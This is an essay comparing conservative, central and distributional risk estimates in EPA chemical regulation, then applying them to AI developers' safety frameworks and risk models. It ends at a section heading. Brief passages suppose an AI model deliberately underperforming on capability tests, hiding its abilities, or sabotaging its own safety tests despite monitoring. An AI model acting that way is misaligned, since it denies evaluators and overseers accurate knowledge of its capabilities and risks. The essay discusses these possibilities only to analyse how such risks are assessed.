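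Formaldehyde, a common industrial chemical and air pollutant, shows how much risk an estimate can omit. The EPA's *Human Health Hazard Assessment* (2024) adopted the agency's earlier finding that inhaled formaldehyde causes myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but left leukaemia out of its risk estimate. Some of the agency's outside advisers saw no biologically plausible way for the chemical to reach the bone marrow, while others accepted the evidence from exposed people. ProPublica reported that official figures put the average cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air at 20 times the agency's goal, and that including leukaemia would raise it to 77 times. Assessors can therefore use a cautious model and still leave out most of the risk that some of the experts they consult believe in.

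One chemical is little evidence of whether surprises usually raise or lower risk estimates, and the record available to Finkel in 1989 was evidence against his view. Every revision that the EPA had proposed by then lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold. Finkel argued that this was because researchers had mostly been looking for evidence that risks were lower.

### Where the research money goes

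Finkel and his allies believed that over the previous decade scientists had put much more effort into theories that would lower risk estimates than into theories that would raise them. Many studied whether a chemical has a harmless threshold or whether people are less sensitive than rats. Far fewer studied whether chemicals reinforce one another, or whether something harmless to rodents can still harm people. If they were right, research will tend to correct estimates that start too high and leave uncorrected those that start too low. Finkel did not think the imbalance was necessarily improper. He wanted the EPA to exploit it by starting with high estimates and making clear that it would listen to new evidence.

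A cautious default can also steer research towards better questions. The EPA based its cancer estimates on whichever group of test animals proved most sensitive. A company that thinks this unfair has a reason to find out which animals resemble people. If the agency averaged all the groups instead, the company could run more of the same tests. Finkel's claim about where the money went was an impression, given without figures.

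Corrections can also overshoot. When the EPA adopted a more detailed model of the solvent methylene chloride, it cut its risk estimate ninefold. Government researchers later found that the old estimate had used cautious inputs and the new one had not. To keep the estimate at the 95th percentile, the agency might have had to raise the old figure by half. Most of the reduction came from dropping this caution, although it appeared to come from better knowledge.

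Finkel's opponents predicted that his rule would discourage research rather than encourage it. They argued that if new evidence counted only once it had made the default implausible, companies and scientists would stop paying for it, and estimates would stay at their cautious starting values. In their example, formaldehyde, the default method gave an upper bound on cancer risk of 1.6% for people breathing air with one part per million. Measurements in rats of how much formaldehyde reached the tissue lowered this to 0.28%, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%, about a fiftieth of the original figure. They considered the revised estimates far more plausible than the default.

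Finkel conceded that conservatism could stifle research if the EPA seemed uninterested in evidence that it had overstated a risk. But the formaldehyde example also supports him, because scientists did the formaldehyde research while the cautious default was in force.

The later history of formaldehyde offers some support to both sides. In 2024 the EPA's advisers reported that most of the information they heard favoured a threshold below which formaldehyde does not cause cancer. Several of them disagreed, and the agency kept the linear model, as Finkel's rule would have required when experts were split. His opponents could fairly call that a frozen default, since the agency had adopted the linear approach almost 40 years earlier. In December 2025 the EPA proposed switching to a threshold, which nearly doubled the amount it considered safe to inhale. According to ProPublica, two senior officials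 in the office responsible had worked for the chemical industry's main trade group, which had long lobbied for lower risk estimates. An agency spokesperson said the change corrected flawed analyses. As Finkel expected, most of the pressure was to lower the risk estimate, but scientific consensus did not determine when it changed.

### Getting the order wrong

The objection Finkel took most seriously is that conservative estimates can put risks in the wrong order. Assessors often assumed that someone lives at the boundary of a chemical plant, downwind of it all day. Suppose this assumption gives a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 at a plant with no neighbours, and 1 in 100,000 at another where people live at the fence. A regulator who relied on the estimates would deal with the plant with no neighbours first.

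Errors of this kind can harm people as well as waste money. Whipple suggests that the ban on the sweetener cyclamate may have been such an error, because it led people to use more saccharin, whose risks were also highly uncertain. If assessors are more cautious about one product than about its substitute, regulators may replace a small risk with a larger one.

Finkel proposed stating the degree of caution, keeping it roughly the same across assessments, and calculating separate central estimates only for ranking risks. He added that this would not remove the problem entirely. No single ranking is correct when one risk has the higher mean and another has the higher upper bound.

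### The argument applied to AI companies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a similar complaint about AI developers. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who give their own views rather than the whole institute's, reviewed the safety policies of five companies in 2025. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They think catastrophe from advanced AI is very likely, but argue that the policies are inadequate even for someone less worried.

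Their main technical point is that tests give "a lower bound on capabilities, not an upper bound". Testers who get a model to complete a dangerous task have shown that it can, but if they fail, a user with better prompts or further training may still succeed, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. The critics illustrate this by adding words to the companies' own sentences. Where Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", the critics refer to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks, because it can't apply safeguards to a danger its tests missed.

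The critics also object to what the policies leave out. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them because the capability was not well enough understood. Under Finkel's approach, that poor understanding would be a reason to assume the worst plausible case until evidence showed otherwise. None of the five policies stated how much risk the company would accept with its safeguards in place, or described a process for estimating that risk. The critics suspect commercial motives, since an honest figure might frighten investors and lawmakers. The companies have since revised their policies, so some of these details may be out of date.

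A test result can be a lower bound on what a model can do without being a lower bound on the harm it will cause. Developers may test a model without its safeguards and work harder at misusing it than most attackers would. Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones, so a model that passes may still fail in practice. These points offer little reassurance about a model that hides its abilities, because extra effort by the testers might not reveal them.

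Collman and colleagues want companies to produce "well-calibrated risk estimates" that cover unknown dangers as well as known ones, and to make very conservative decisions if they can't tell how often their tests miss something. They don't ask companies to inflate their estimates, and they expect honest ones to be high enough. This puts them closer to Page than to Finkel.

Finkel's rule would be hard to apply to the largest AI risks because it depends on scientists agreeing about what is plausible. For a carcinogen, they could choose from a short list of curves that fitted the same data. AI researchers have no comparable list, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from negligible to very high. If a regulator counted every scenario that some experts find plausible, the worst would be human extinction, and probably no advanced model could pass. Requiring a general consensus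 first would force her to ignore most of the dangers that worry the critics. The rule is easier to use for narrower questions, such as how much better prompting will improve a model's score over the next year, because developers can compare past results.

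## The case for unbiased estimates, with the caution placed in the decision

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), eight years before Finkel wrote his appendix, the Harvard policy scholars Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that caution belongs in the decision and not in the estimate. They objected to the EPA's new cancer guidelines, which told assessors to aim for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. The agency's leaders usually saw only that number, without the range of plausible values or the most likely one. In most cases the plausible lower bound was zero.

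Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report a range of estimates with a probability for each. For most health risks, policy makers should then base their decisions on the mean. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it gives cancer to 1 in 10,000. The mean is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 10/100,000 = 1.9/100,000,

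or about 2 in 100,000. This is about a fifth of the figure the EPA would have used, but nearly twice the most likely value. They objected to using the most likely value too, because it ignores a one-in-ten chance that the risk is ten times higher.

A society that dreads death from cancer more than other deaths can still spend more to prevent it. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to choosing between two reading courses, one of which works better for poor students. A school that cares most about those students should give their progress more weight but has no reason to exaggerate how much the course helps them.

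### Choosing the deadlier chemical

In their best-known example, a person has to be exposed to one of two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it causes cancer in 1 person in 1,000. Someone who compares upper bounds will choose A. But the mean risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, so choosing A doubles the chance of cancer.

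B's uncertainty isn't a reason to accept a somewhat higher risk from the other chemical. With either one, a person gets cancer or doesn't, so only the probability matters, however much she dislikes risk. Insurance is different because it changes what happens to people after a loss. That is why they pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although their expected loss is only $100.

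The argument is less decisive for a whole population. If a million people are exposed, A causes about 100 cancers a year. B has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 and a 95% chance of causing none, an average of 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser's cancer figures are ten times smaller, apparently by mistake, but the comparison is the same.) A regulator who thinks 1,000 cancers are more than 20 times as bad as 100 should choose A. Some writers have proposed that the badness of an accident rises with the square of the number killed, which would make 1,000 cancers 100 times as bad as 100. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very sceptical of this view because it implies that preventing a million separate deaths is worth no more than preventing one accident that kills 1,000.

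They also thought the question hardly mattered for pollutants, which cause scattered cases rather than disasters. That answer doesn't apply to an AI failure that could harm a great many people at once. But a regulator who gives disasters extra weight still needs to know how probable they are, and an inflated probability would make her count the same concern twice.

### Risks in the wrong order

Finkel accepted that conservative estimates can rank risks wrongly. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example in which one substance, here called C, is twice as dangerous as another, D. Assessors overstate C's risk by a factor of 2 and D's by a factor of 10, so D appears more dangerous. The table adds illustrative numbers, including what happens if an official suspects the estimates are inflated and divides them all by ten.

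| | Substance C | Substance D |
|---|---|---|
| True risk per 100,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Assessors' estimate | 4 | 10 |
| Estimate after the official's discount | 0.4 | 1 |

If C and D are competing pesticides and the regulator bans D, farmers will use more of C and the number of cancers will rise.

Uniform rules don't prevent this. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, a chemical tested on many species will tend to look worse than one tested on two. An assessment that multiplies five separate factors, each set at twice its mean, comes out 32 times too high, while one with a single doubled factor comes out only two times too high. Poorly understood risks also leave more room for exaggeration than familiar ones. In the American debate over air bags, people considered estimates of lives saved very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely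 differed by a factor of 100.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's real-world example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the lead in gasoline. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, a carcinogen. For lead, the agency counted only harms documented near the levels people actually encountered. Its estimate of 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were about them. For benzene, assessors took the risk to workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line down to a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the whole population.

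The comparison was biased against lead control, but it did not change the decision. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions, because leaded fuel was ruining the catalytic converters that remove them. The case is good evidence that assessors treated the two risks unequally, but it also suggests that a wrong ranking is mainly a danger when the true risks are fairly close.

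### What people use instead

Whipple, whose 1986 paper reached a similar conclusion, argued that regulators should judge a restriction by the net reduction in risk. An electricity company has to supply power, so it may burn more oil if regulators restrict coal, and more coal if they make nuclear power unattractive. Whipple thought conservative estimates might still rank two carcinogens reasonably well if assessors had made the same assumptions about both. Coal and nuclear power have too little in common for that, so he preferred mean estimates for comparing them.

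He was less sure that exaggerating one risk takes money away from others. An agency has limited staff, but producers pay most of the cost of controls, and no law caps the total. Political resistance may cap it in practice, though the public may be willing to spend more on uncertain risks because it finds them disturbing. Substitution is therefore the stronger objection to conservatism, since it can raise the total risk even when money is plentiful.

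This mistake is especially likely with new products. Nichols and Zeckhauser, drawing on the legal writer Peter Huber, point out that a new product has to be proved safe, while existing ones are "innocent until proved guilty". Nobody knows how widely people will use the new product, so assessors assume heavy use. Often nobody assesses the product it would replace.

The same could happen with AI models. Suppose a company's current model has given dangerously wrong advice in 400 of 10 million medical conversations, or 4 per 100,000. The company tries a new model in 100,000 similar conversations and finds one dangerous answer. The 95% upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 4.7 per 100,000, so a board that compares this bound with the current model's record will keep the current model.

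That is probably the wrong choice. If the board had no reason beforehand to favour one failure rate over another, the new model's mean rate is 2 per 100,000, and it has only about a 9% chance of being worse than the old one. At 10 million medical conversations a month, keeping the old model leads to about 200 extra dangerous answers monthly. Using upper bounds for both models wouldn't help, because the old model has so much data that its bound is only 4.3 per 100,000. The same argument applies if the alternative is a rival company's model with the same record.

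But the mean must include dangers the trial could not reveal. People may ask a more capable model for riskier help, or attackers may find a new way around its safeguards. Suppose the board thinks there is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would raise the failure rate to 1,000 per 100,000. The mean then rises from 2 to about 12, three times the old model's rate, and the board should keep the old model unless it could find and fix the flaw quickly. The 1% is a guess, but the board can debate it and look for evidence. If the board reports only 4.7, it leaves the hidden flaw out of the calculation.

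### Officials who learn to discount

Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected that once policy makers knew the numbers were inflated, some would discount them and rely more on what industry can afford or on short-term political pressure. Whipple thought such discounting made regulation less predictable and more arbitrary. It can also leave people less protected than an unbiased estimate would. For example, the official in the table who divides every estimate by ten gets D right but treats C as a fifth as dangerous as it is.

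The EPA has discounted its own figures in this way. It found that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, but decided that outdoor air did not contribute significantly to it, despite finding some risk in the air around facilities that release the chemical. One reason it gave was that its modelling included "extremely conservative assumptions". It also cited doubts about the cancer evidence and the breakdown of formaldehyde in the air, so the decision may have been right. But the agency had put caution into the estimate and then removed an unstated amount of it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much was left.

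### Probabilities that nobody has

The main difficulty with using the mean is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Whipple acknowledged that assessors often have no reasonable way to weigh one assumption against another, and that asking experts for their personal estimates raises the question of whose to accept. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged a similar problem in extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to people. They wrote that the only recourse, until biologists understood more, was to ask several experts for subjective probabilities. They therefore called the full method a goal for long-range reform and proposed starting with simpler changes, such as more realistic assumptions about how people are exposed.

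How much the probabilities matter depends on how far apart the theories' risk estimates are. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's first example, raising the chance of the higher risk from 10% to 50% raises the mean risk from 1.9 to 5.5 per 100,000, less than a threefold change. But if one theory implies a serious risk and the other implies none, the mean is proportional to the probability of the first theory, so two experts who put that probability at 1% and 50% will produce estimates of the mean that differ by a factor of 50.

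A regulator who uses the upper bound to avoid choosing probabilities is still acting as if the worst theory were certain. Sometimes she can decide without an exact number. Chemical B is the safer choice as long as the chance that it is dangerous is below 10%, so experts who put that chance at 1% and 8% can agree on what to do. If one expert says 5% and another says 30%, the regulator has to decide whom to believe, so the resulting expected value isn't objective.

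### Value judgments in a central estimate

Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that conservative assessors passed off policy choices as science, but an assessor who reports a mean makes such choices too. They argued that an estimate of the risk to a whole population should reflect people who are less sensitive than average as well as those who are more sensitive. This gives the right number of cases. But suppose 1% of people face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and everyone else faces none. The average is 1 in 100,000, which looks acceptable even though the people in danger face 100 times that risk. Whether to protect the average person or the most vulnerable is a policy choice.

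David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy administrator, has since made a similar point in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026). He lists several "science policy judgments" that assessors make, including which uncertainty factors to apply, how large an effect counts as harmful, which population matters most and what shape of curve to use. Assessors still have to make all of these judgments when they report the mean.

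### US policy since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It says federal employees must be open about how likely their assumptions are. They should base decisions on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action", an exception that could be broad. The order cites a case that Nichols and Zeckhauser could have used, in which a federal appeals court overturned a National Marine Fisheries Service opinion based on a worst-case forecast for right whales that the agency believed was "very likely" wrong.

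Unlike the order, their proposal would have kept unlikely scenarios and weighted them by their probability. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 2 in 100,000, but an agency that left out the unlikely case would report only about half of that. The order lets officials be cautious for non-scientific reasons, but does not direct them to restore the caution that assessors remove.

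Fotouhi's April 2026 memo applied the order to the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the programme that had assessed the toxicity of chemicals for the whole agency. He objected that stacked conservative assumptions could produce "safe" levels far below those that occur naturally in the environment or the human body. He made the offices that write regulations responsible for future assessments, arguing that they understood their own legal duties best and that reconciling IRIS values with those duties had delayed some rules.

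Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted a barrier between risk assessment and risk management. The Environmental Defense Fund, in *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks*, accused the EPA of eliminating that barrier. Separate offices may also choose different degrees of caution, which would make wrong rankings of risks more likely. In *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), which covers the six months to January 2026, the EPA reported that it was still developing agency-wide guidance and metrics.

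Nichols and Zeckhauser warned that the public might see attempts to make risk estimates less conservative as politicising risk assessment, unless it first understood how much the estimates overstated risk. In October 2026 the environmental group NRDC published *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda*, which describes the government's changes to rules on carcinogens as a deliberate campaign to help industry.

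One of those carcinogens is ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment. In March 2026 the EPA proposed to repeal the risk-based limits on sterilising plants that it had set two years earlier. Its first reason was that it now believed the Clean Air Act allowed only one such risk review, which it had completed in 2006. Its second was that the risk estimate behind the limits was too uncertain. Using what it called the "statistical central estimate" instead of an upper confidence limit could have made the estimate up to three times lower, and also choosing a different curve could have made it up to five times lower. The EPA did not specify in that passage whether the central estimate was a mean or a median, and Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument supports only the mean.

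A fivefold reduction would not by itself justify repeal. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, notes in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026) that the EPA had found about 19,000 people near the plants with a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million. Dividing that risk by five would still leave it above 20 in a million. The Act calls for risk-based standards if the limits based on available technology leave the most exposed person with a risk of 1 in a million or more.

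The EPA's fact sheet on the proposal also refers to a "grave risk" to American lives if the 2024 rule forced plants to close, since hospitals need sterile equipment. This is the kind of risk transfer Whipple described, and it could be a good reason to relax the limits. But according to the Environmental Protection Network, the EPA did not assess how the extra emissions would affect health, so it could not work out the net change in risk.

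The EPA's December 2025 proposal on formaldehyde also cites the executive order. In *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), the agency dropped its separate numerical estimate of cancer risk, reasoning that a limit low enough to prevent irritation would also prevent cancer. It also lowered part of the uncertainty factor for differences among people from 3 to 1, because irritation occurs where the gas touches the body and depends little on how people absorb and clear it. The EPA's advisers had recommended a smaller factor, and the agency still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk. California's health-hazard agency, OEHHA (2026), objected that the revision was not based on new science.

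Correcting an estimate that was too high from the start doesn't require new science. The more serious problem, by Nichols and Zeckhauser's standard, is that the EPA replaced one theory with another instead of weighing both, although some of its advisers still accepted the linear model. A regulator who gave that model a 20% chance of being right, and thought exposures were too low to cause cancer if it was wrong, would still count a fifth of the cancer risk it predicts. She couldn't do that with the EPA's draft, because it doesn't estimate the risk under the linear model.

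## The case for reporting the whole range and choosing the caution openly

A single risk estimate, whether cautious or central, doesn't show how unsure the assessor was. People who hold the third position want assessors to report the whole range of plausible risks, with a probability for each part. Officials would then choose how cautious to be and state their choice.

Finkel and his opponents largely agreed on reporting the whole range. Nichols and Zeckhauser, however, would always take the mean of the distribution. The third position lets an official choose the mean, the 95th percentile or something else, as long as everyone can see the choice.

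### What a single number hides

WHO's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017), first published in 2014, makes this case against conventional safe doses. A conventional dose has no stated level of protection, and it does not separate how toxic the chemical is from how little is known about it.

Suppose one chemical starts to harm people at between 1 and 3 mg a day, and another at between 1 and 300 mg. A cautious assessor would set a limit of 1 mg a day for both. If people take in 5 mg of each a day, the first is almost certainly harming them, while the second may well be harmless. A regulator who saw only the limits would treat the two chemicals alike, but one who saw both ranges would probably restrict the first and pay for research on the second.

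WHO points out that "more conservative" can mean two things here. *Coverage* is the probability that a limit is low enough to meet its goal. The *degree of uncertainty* is the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom, which is 3 for the first chemical and 300 for the second. An official can choose the coverage, but only better evidence will reduce the degree of uncertainty.

A central estimate hides the same information, along with what Finkel called a value judgment about how bad it is to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

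### Replacing each factor with a distribution

Weihsueh Chiu of the EPA and Wout Slob of RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, were lead authors of the WHO guidance. Their 2015 paper, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, sets out the method in full. Officials first choose the size of effect they want to prevent, the share of people who may still suffer it, and the confidence they require. The assessor then calculates the *probabilistic reference dose*, which is the dose that meets all three requirements.

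In one of Chiu and Slob's examples, a chemical changes the body weight of rats. The goal is for no more than 1% of people to have a weight change of 5% or more. A conventional assessor would divide the BMDL from the rat study, 5.6 mg/kg/day, by the usual two factors of 10. Chiu and Slob instead use a distribution at each step. The middle column below gives approximate medians, and the ranges for the two divisors come from Chiu and Slob's formulas, assuming a person weighs 70 kg.

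| Step | Conventional value | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that changes a rat's weight by 5% (mg/kg/day) | 5.6 | 8 | 5.6–11 |
| Divisor from rat to typical person | 10 | 4.4 | 1.4–14 |
| Divisor from typical person to the most sensitive 1% | 10 | 5.7 | 2.2–41 |
| Resulting dose for people (mg/kg/day) | 0.056 | 0.3 | 0.031–1.4 |

The rat-to-person divisor has two parts. One corrects for body size and has a median of 4.4. The other allows for the chance that people are unusually sensitive or resistant to this particular chemical. Its median is 1 because, over many chemicals, the differences go in both directions. For the last divisor, Chiu and Slob used 63 datasets on how much people differ in absorbing chemicals and in reacting to them.

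To combine the steps, a computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the resulting dose, and repeats this ten million times. In 95% of the draws the dose is above 0.031 mg/kg/day, so a regulator who wants 95% confidence would set the limit there. The same distributions give about 90% confidence for the conventional limit of 0.056, so a regulator who is satisfied with 90% can keep it. A limit at the median, 0.3, would have a 50% chance of being too high.

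The calculation also shows which research would help. Uncertainty about how much people differ accounts for nearly two-thirds of the spread in the final dose, and uncertainty in the rat study for only about 3%, so even a perfect rat study would barely narrow the range. A better study would help more when the existing one is worse. In one of WHO's examples, which starts from the NOAEL of a short rat study, the NOAEL is the largest source of uncertainty.

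### How cautious the old methods were

Assessors can use a distribution to measure the caution in a conventional limit. WHO did this for 16 typical cases, again aiming to protect all but 1% of people. Where the animals had received the chemical for most of their lives and assessors divided by 100, the chance that the limit met this goal ranged from 76% to 94%, and it was lowest for mice. Where the study was short and assessors divided by 1,000, the chance was between 94% and 99%. WHO considers these figures fairly high, but they mean that the chance of a limit being too lax varied from about 1% to 24%, and nobody had chosen that variation.

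The EPA's straight-line method for carcinogens is uneven too. Chiu and Slob applied it to a study of stomach tumours in mice and compared it with two probabilistic calculations. In one, an animal gets a tumour once the dose passes that animal's own threshold. In the other, tumours occur by chance, and the dose determines the probability.

| Share of people who get a tumour | Straight-line dose (mg/kg/day) | 95%-confidence dose, personal thresholds | 95%-confidence dose, chance |
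|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.0062 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00022 | 0.0013 | 0.00018 |

For a goal of 1 in 100, the straight line falls short of 95% confidence whether or not people have thresholds. For a goal of 1 in 10,000, it is about six times stricter than necessary if they do and slightly too lax if they don't. How cautious the straight line is therefore depends on the goal and on which theory is right, though Finkel defended it as the cautious choice among plausible theories.

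### Slow adoption

In 2009, the National Academies' *Science and Decisions* urged the EPA to estimate the risk at low doses for all harms, as it already did for cancer, instead of only naming a dose presumed safe. Such estimates matter when a limit is expensive to meet. As Chiu and Slob note, a conventional reference dose lets an official say only that harm above it "cannot be excluded", so she can't compare the cost of lowering exposure with the benefit.

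*Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* sets out the committee's three proposed models of how harm depends on dose. In the first, each person has a threshold, but the number of people harmed still rises in proportion to the dose. This could happen if other exposures had already brought some people so close to their thresholds that a small additional dose would push a few of them over. In the second, people have thresholds and the number harmed doesn't rise in proportion to the dose. In the third, both each person's risk and the number harmed rise in proportion to the dose. Assessors need to understand how the chemical acts to choose between these models, and often they don't.

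The National Academies also found no guidance on how detailed an uncertainty analysis should be. Few assessors took up the proposals quickly. Seven years later, the pesticide study *Public health and chronic low chlordecone exposure in Guadeloupe, Part 1* still described itself as one of the first designed to implement them. The EPA has not made probabilistic reference doses part of its official procedure, according to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a 2026 assessment of the industrial chemical HFPO-DA. That assessment calculated a conventional reference dose of 0.001 mg/kg/day and a probabilistic one of 0.0005.

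### Simulating the harm from an AI model

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI try to connect the capabilities that AI companies test for with the harm likely to follow. They start with a specific route to harm, such as a type of cyberattack by a type of criminal, and split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate these quantities for a world without AI help, then estimate how much each would change if an AI model reached a given score on a relevant test. They give a most likely value and a range for every quantity, and a computer combines the ranges by drawing values from them at random, as in the toxicology example.

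The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this to nine cyberattack scenarios. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI through a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, saw one another's reasoning and revised. Because experts are scarce, the researchers also had language models produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values.

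An invented example shows what such a simulation produces. The example merges the stages of the attack into a single chance of success to keep it short.

| Quantity | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups using this attack | 20 | 10–40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 2–12.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 2% | 0.4–10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $1–25 million |
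| Multiplier on the success rate from AI help | 3 | 1–9 |

If each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, the expected yearly damage without AI has a median of $10 million and a 90% range of about $0.8 million to $130 million. With AI help, the median is $30 million and the range is about $2 million to $480 million. The probability that the expected yearly damage exceeds $100 million rises from 7% to 24%. A board or regulator can compare this probability with a limit set in advance, as aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

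Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make it easier to learn from mistakes. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the yearly damage from a type of attack by ten and losses stay flat, the researchers know the model needs fixing. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. But there is still little data on harm caused with the help of AI, so any of these models is hard to check for now.

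### Ranges that are too narrow

The cyberattack simulation assumes that the five estimates err independently, so one that is too low will often offset another that is too high. But experts who read the same reports and have seen the same attacks may all be wrong in the same direction. If a single misjudgment, such as underrating how quickly criminals learn, pushed all five estimates the same way, the 90% range would run from $80,000 to $11 billion, and the chance of exceeding $100 million would be 37% rather than 24%. Asking more experts wouldn't reveal the shared error. Language models trained on much the same text may have even more errors in common. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

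A range also covers only what the assessor included, so an attack missing from the nine scenarios adds nothing to the total. In toxicology, Chiu and Slob found no good way to quantify the uncertainty in choosing which study and effect to use. They kept the usual practice of picking the most sensitive, and warned that the result might therefore be more conservative than it appears. The HFPO-DA assessment made a less cautious choice when it set aside evidence of harm to the immune system that the EPA had cited. Such choices can matter more than the twofold gap between that assessment's conventional and probabilistic doses.

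Some distributions are little more than assumptions, especially in their tails. In the rat example, the goal was to protect 99% of people. If a regulator wanted to protect all but 1 in 100,000 with the same 95% confidence, the formula would give a limit of about 0.0016 mg/kg/day, a twentieth of the original. But that figure assumes that human sensitivity follows a lognormal curve far beyond the range of the 63 datasets. WHO calls doubt about the distributions *secondary uncertainty* and recommends varying them to see how much the result changes. If nobody can say how wrong the distributions might be, assessors should tell officials that.

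An assessor who could only guess how probable each rival theory is can report the dose under each one separately, as Chiu and Slob did for the tumours. The official then has to weight the theories herself or decide without weights.

### Ranges that someone has adjusted

Finkel warned in 1989 that uncertainty analyses are expensive, hard to explain and open to "subtle manipulation by interested parties". In the cyberattack example, suppose a regulator allows a model's release only if the chance of more than $100 million in yearly damage is below 20%. At 24%, the model fails. No existing data could settle whether AI help doubles or triples the success rate, but if the developer persuades the experts that it only doubles it, the chance falls to 17% and the model passes.

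A single conservative number is open to the same pressure. The EPA raised its uncertainty factor for missing studies of HFPO-DA from 3 to 10 between its 2018 draft and its 2021 final assessment, which by itself made the limit about three times stricter. But anyone can see and dispute that change, because the factor is one of a handful of round numbers. A simulation has dozens of inputs, which few outsiders have the time or skill to check, and disclosing the final percentile does little good if those inputs are hidden.

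### Ranges too wide to use

In WHO's typical cases, the top of the range was between 73 and 283 times the bottom. An official often doesn't need a narrower range, though she might reasonably ask what to do with one this wide, or use it as an excuse to do nothing. In the rat example, she can leave the chemical alone if people take in less than 0.031 mg/kg/day, and she should act if they take in more than 1.4. RIVM's *APROBA PLUS manual 2.0* (2025) describes a standalone spreadsheet tool that makes this comparison by plotting the uncertainty in the safe dose against the uncertainty in people's exposure.

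She has to choose between those two doses. A wide range makes that choice more visible, but no harder than it already was. If she keeps exposure at 0.1 mg/kg/day, she has to admit that she is accepting a substantial chance of missing her own goal. Under the old system, she could have said that the number came from the scientists. This is the best argument for giving officials a distribution, and it may also be one reason they have been slow to ask for one.

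### When an argument may be worth more than a number

Some AI failures have no past record and no agreed list of steps leading to harm. Suppose a company asks five experts how likely its new model is to sabotage its own safety tests, and they answer with probabilities from 0.1% to 30%. The company can report that range, but the range gives little indication of what to fix. It could also make a written argument that the model can't tell tests from real use, that monitoring would catch any attempt, and that staff would then have time to respond. A reviewer can challenge each claim, and if one fails, the company knows what to work on.

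In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give some support to this view, although they don't say outright that an argument is better than a number. They expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI because it is so uncertain. They also point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and not only because it didn't crash in tests. An argument can include such decisions, which are hard to turn into a probability. They note that multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for the very worst outcomes, since even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to outweigh everything else. British safety law instead requires companies to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

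That test still requires numbers, at least a rough estimate of how much risk a precaution removes. An argument can also be persuasive and wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. Later events can at least show that a number was wrong, which may be much harder to do with a vague argument.

Touzet and colleagues would use both, with estimates from risk models serving as evidence in a safety case. They looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. An engineer can give such a guarantee for a reactor because she knows what each part does. Nobody understands a large AI model in that much detail, so for the worst failures developers have to rely on arguments and wide ranges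 where other industries would demand a guarantee.

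## Whether AI failure forecasts err high or low

A developer needs to know whether forecasts of AI failures usually err high or low before adding a margin to them. A tenfold margin corrects forecasts that are usually ten times too low, but it makes forecasts that are already ten times too high a hundred times too high. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have compared some forecasts with actual results, and the direction of the error depends on the forecasting method.

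### What a clean test can rule out

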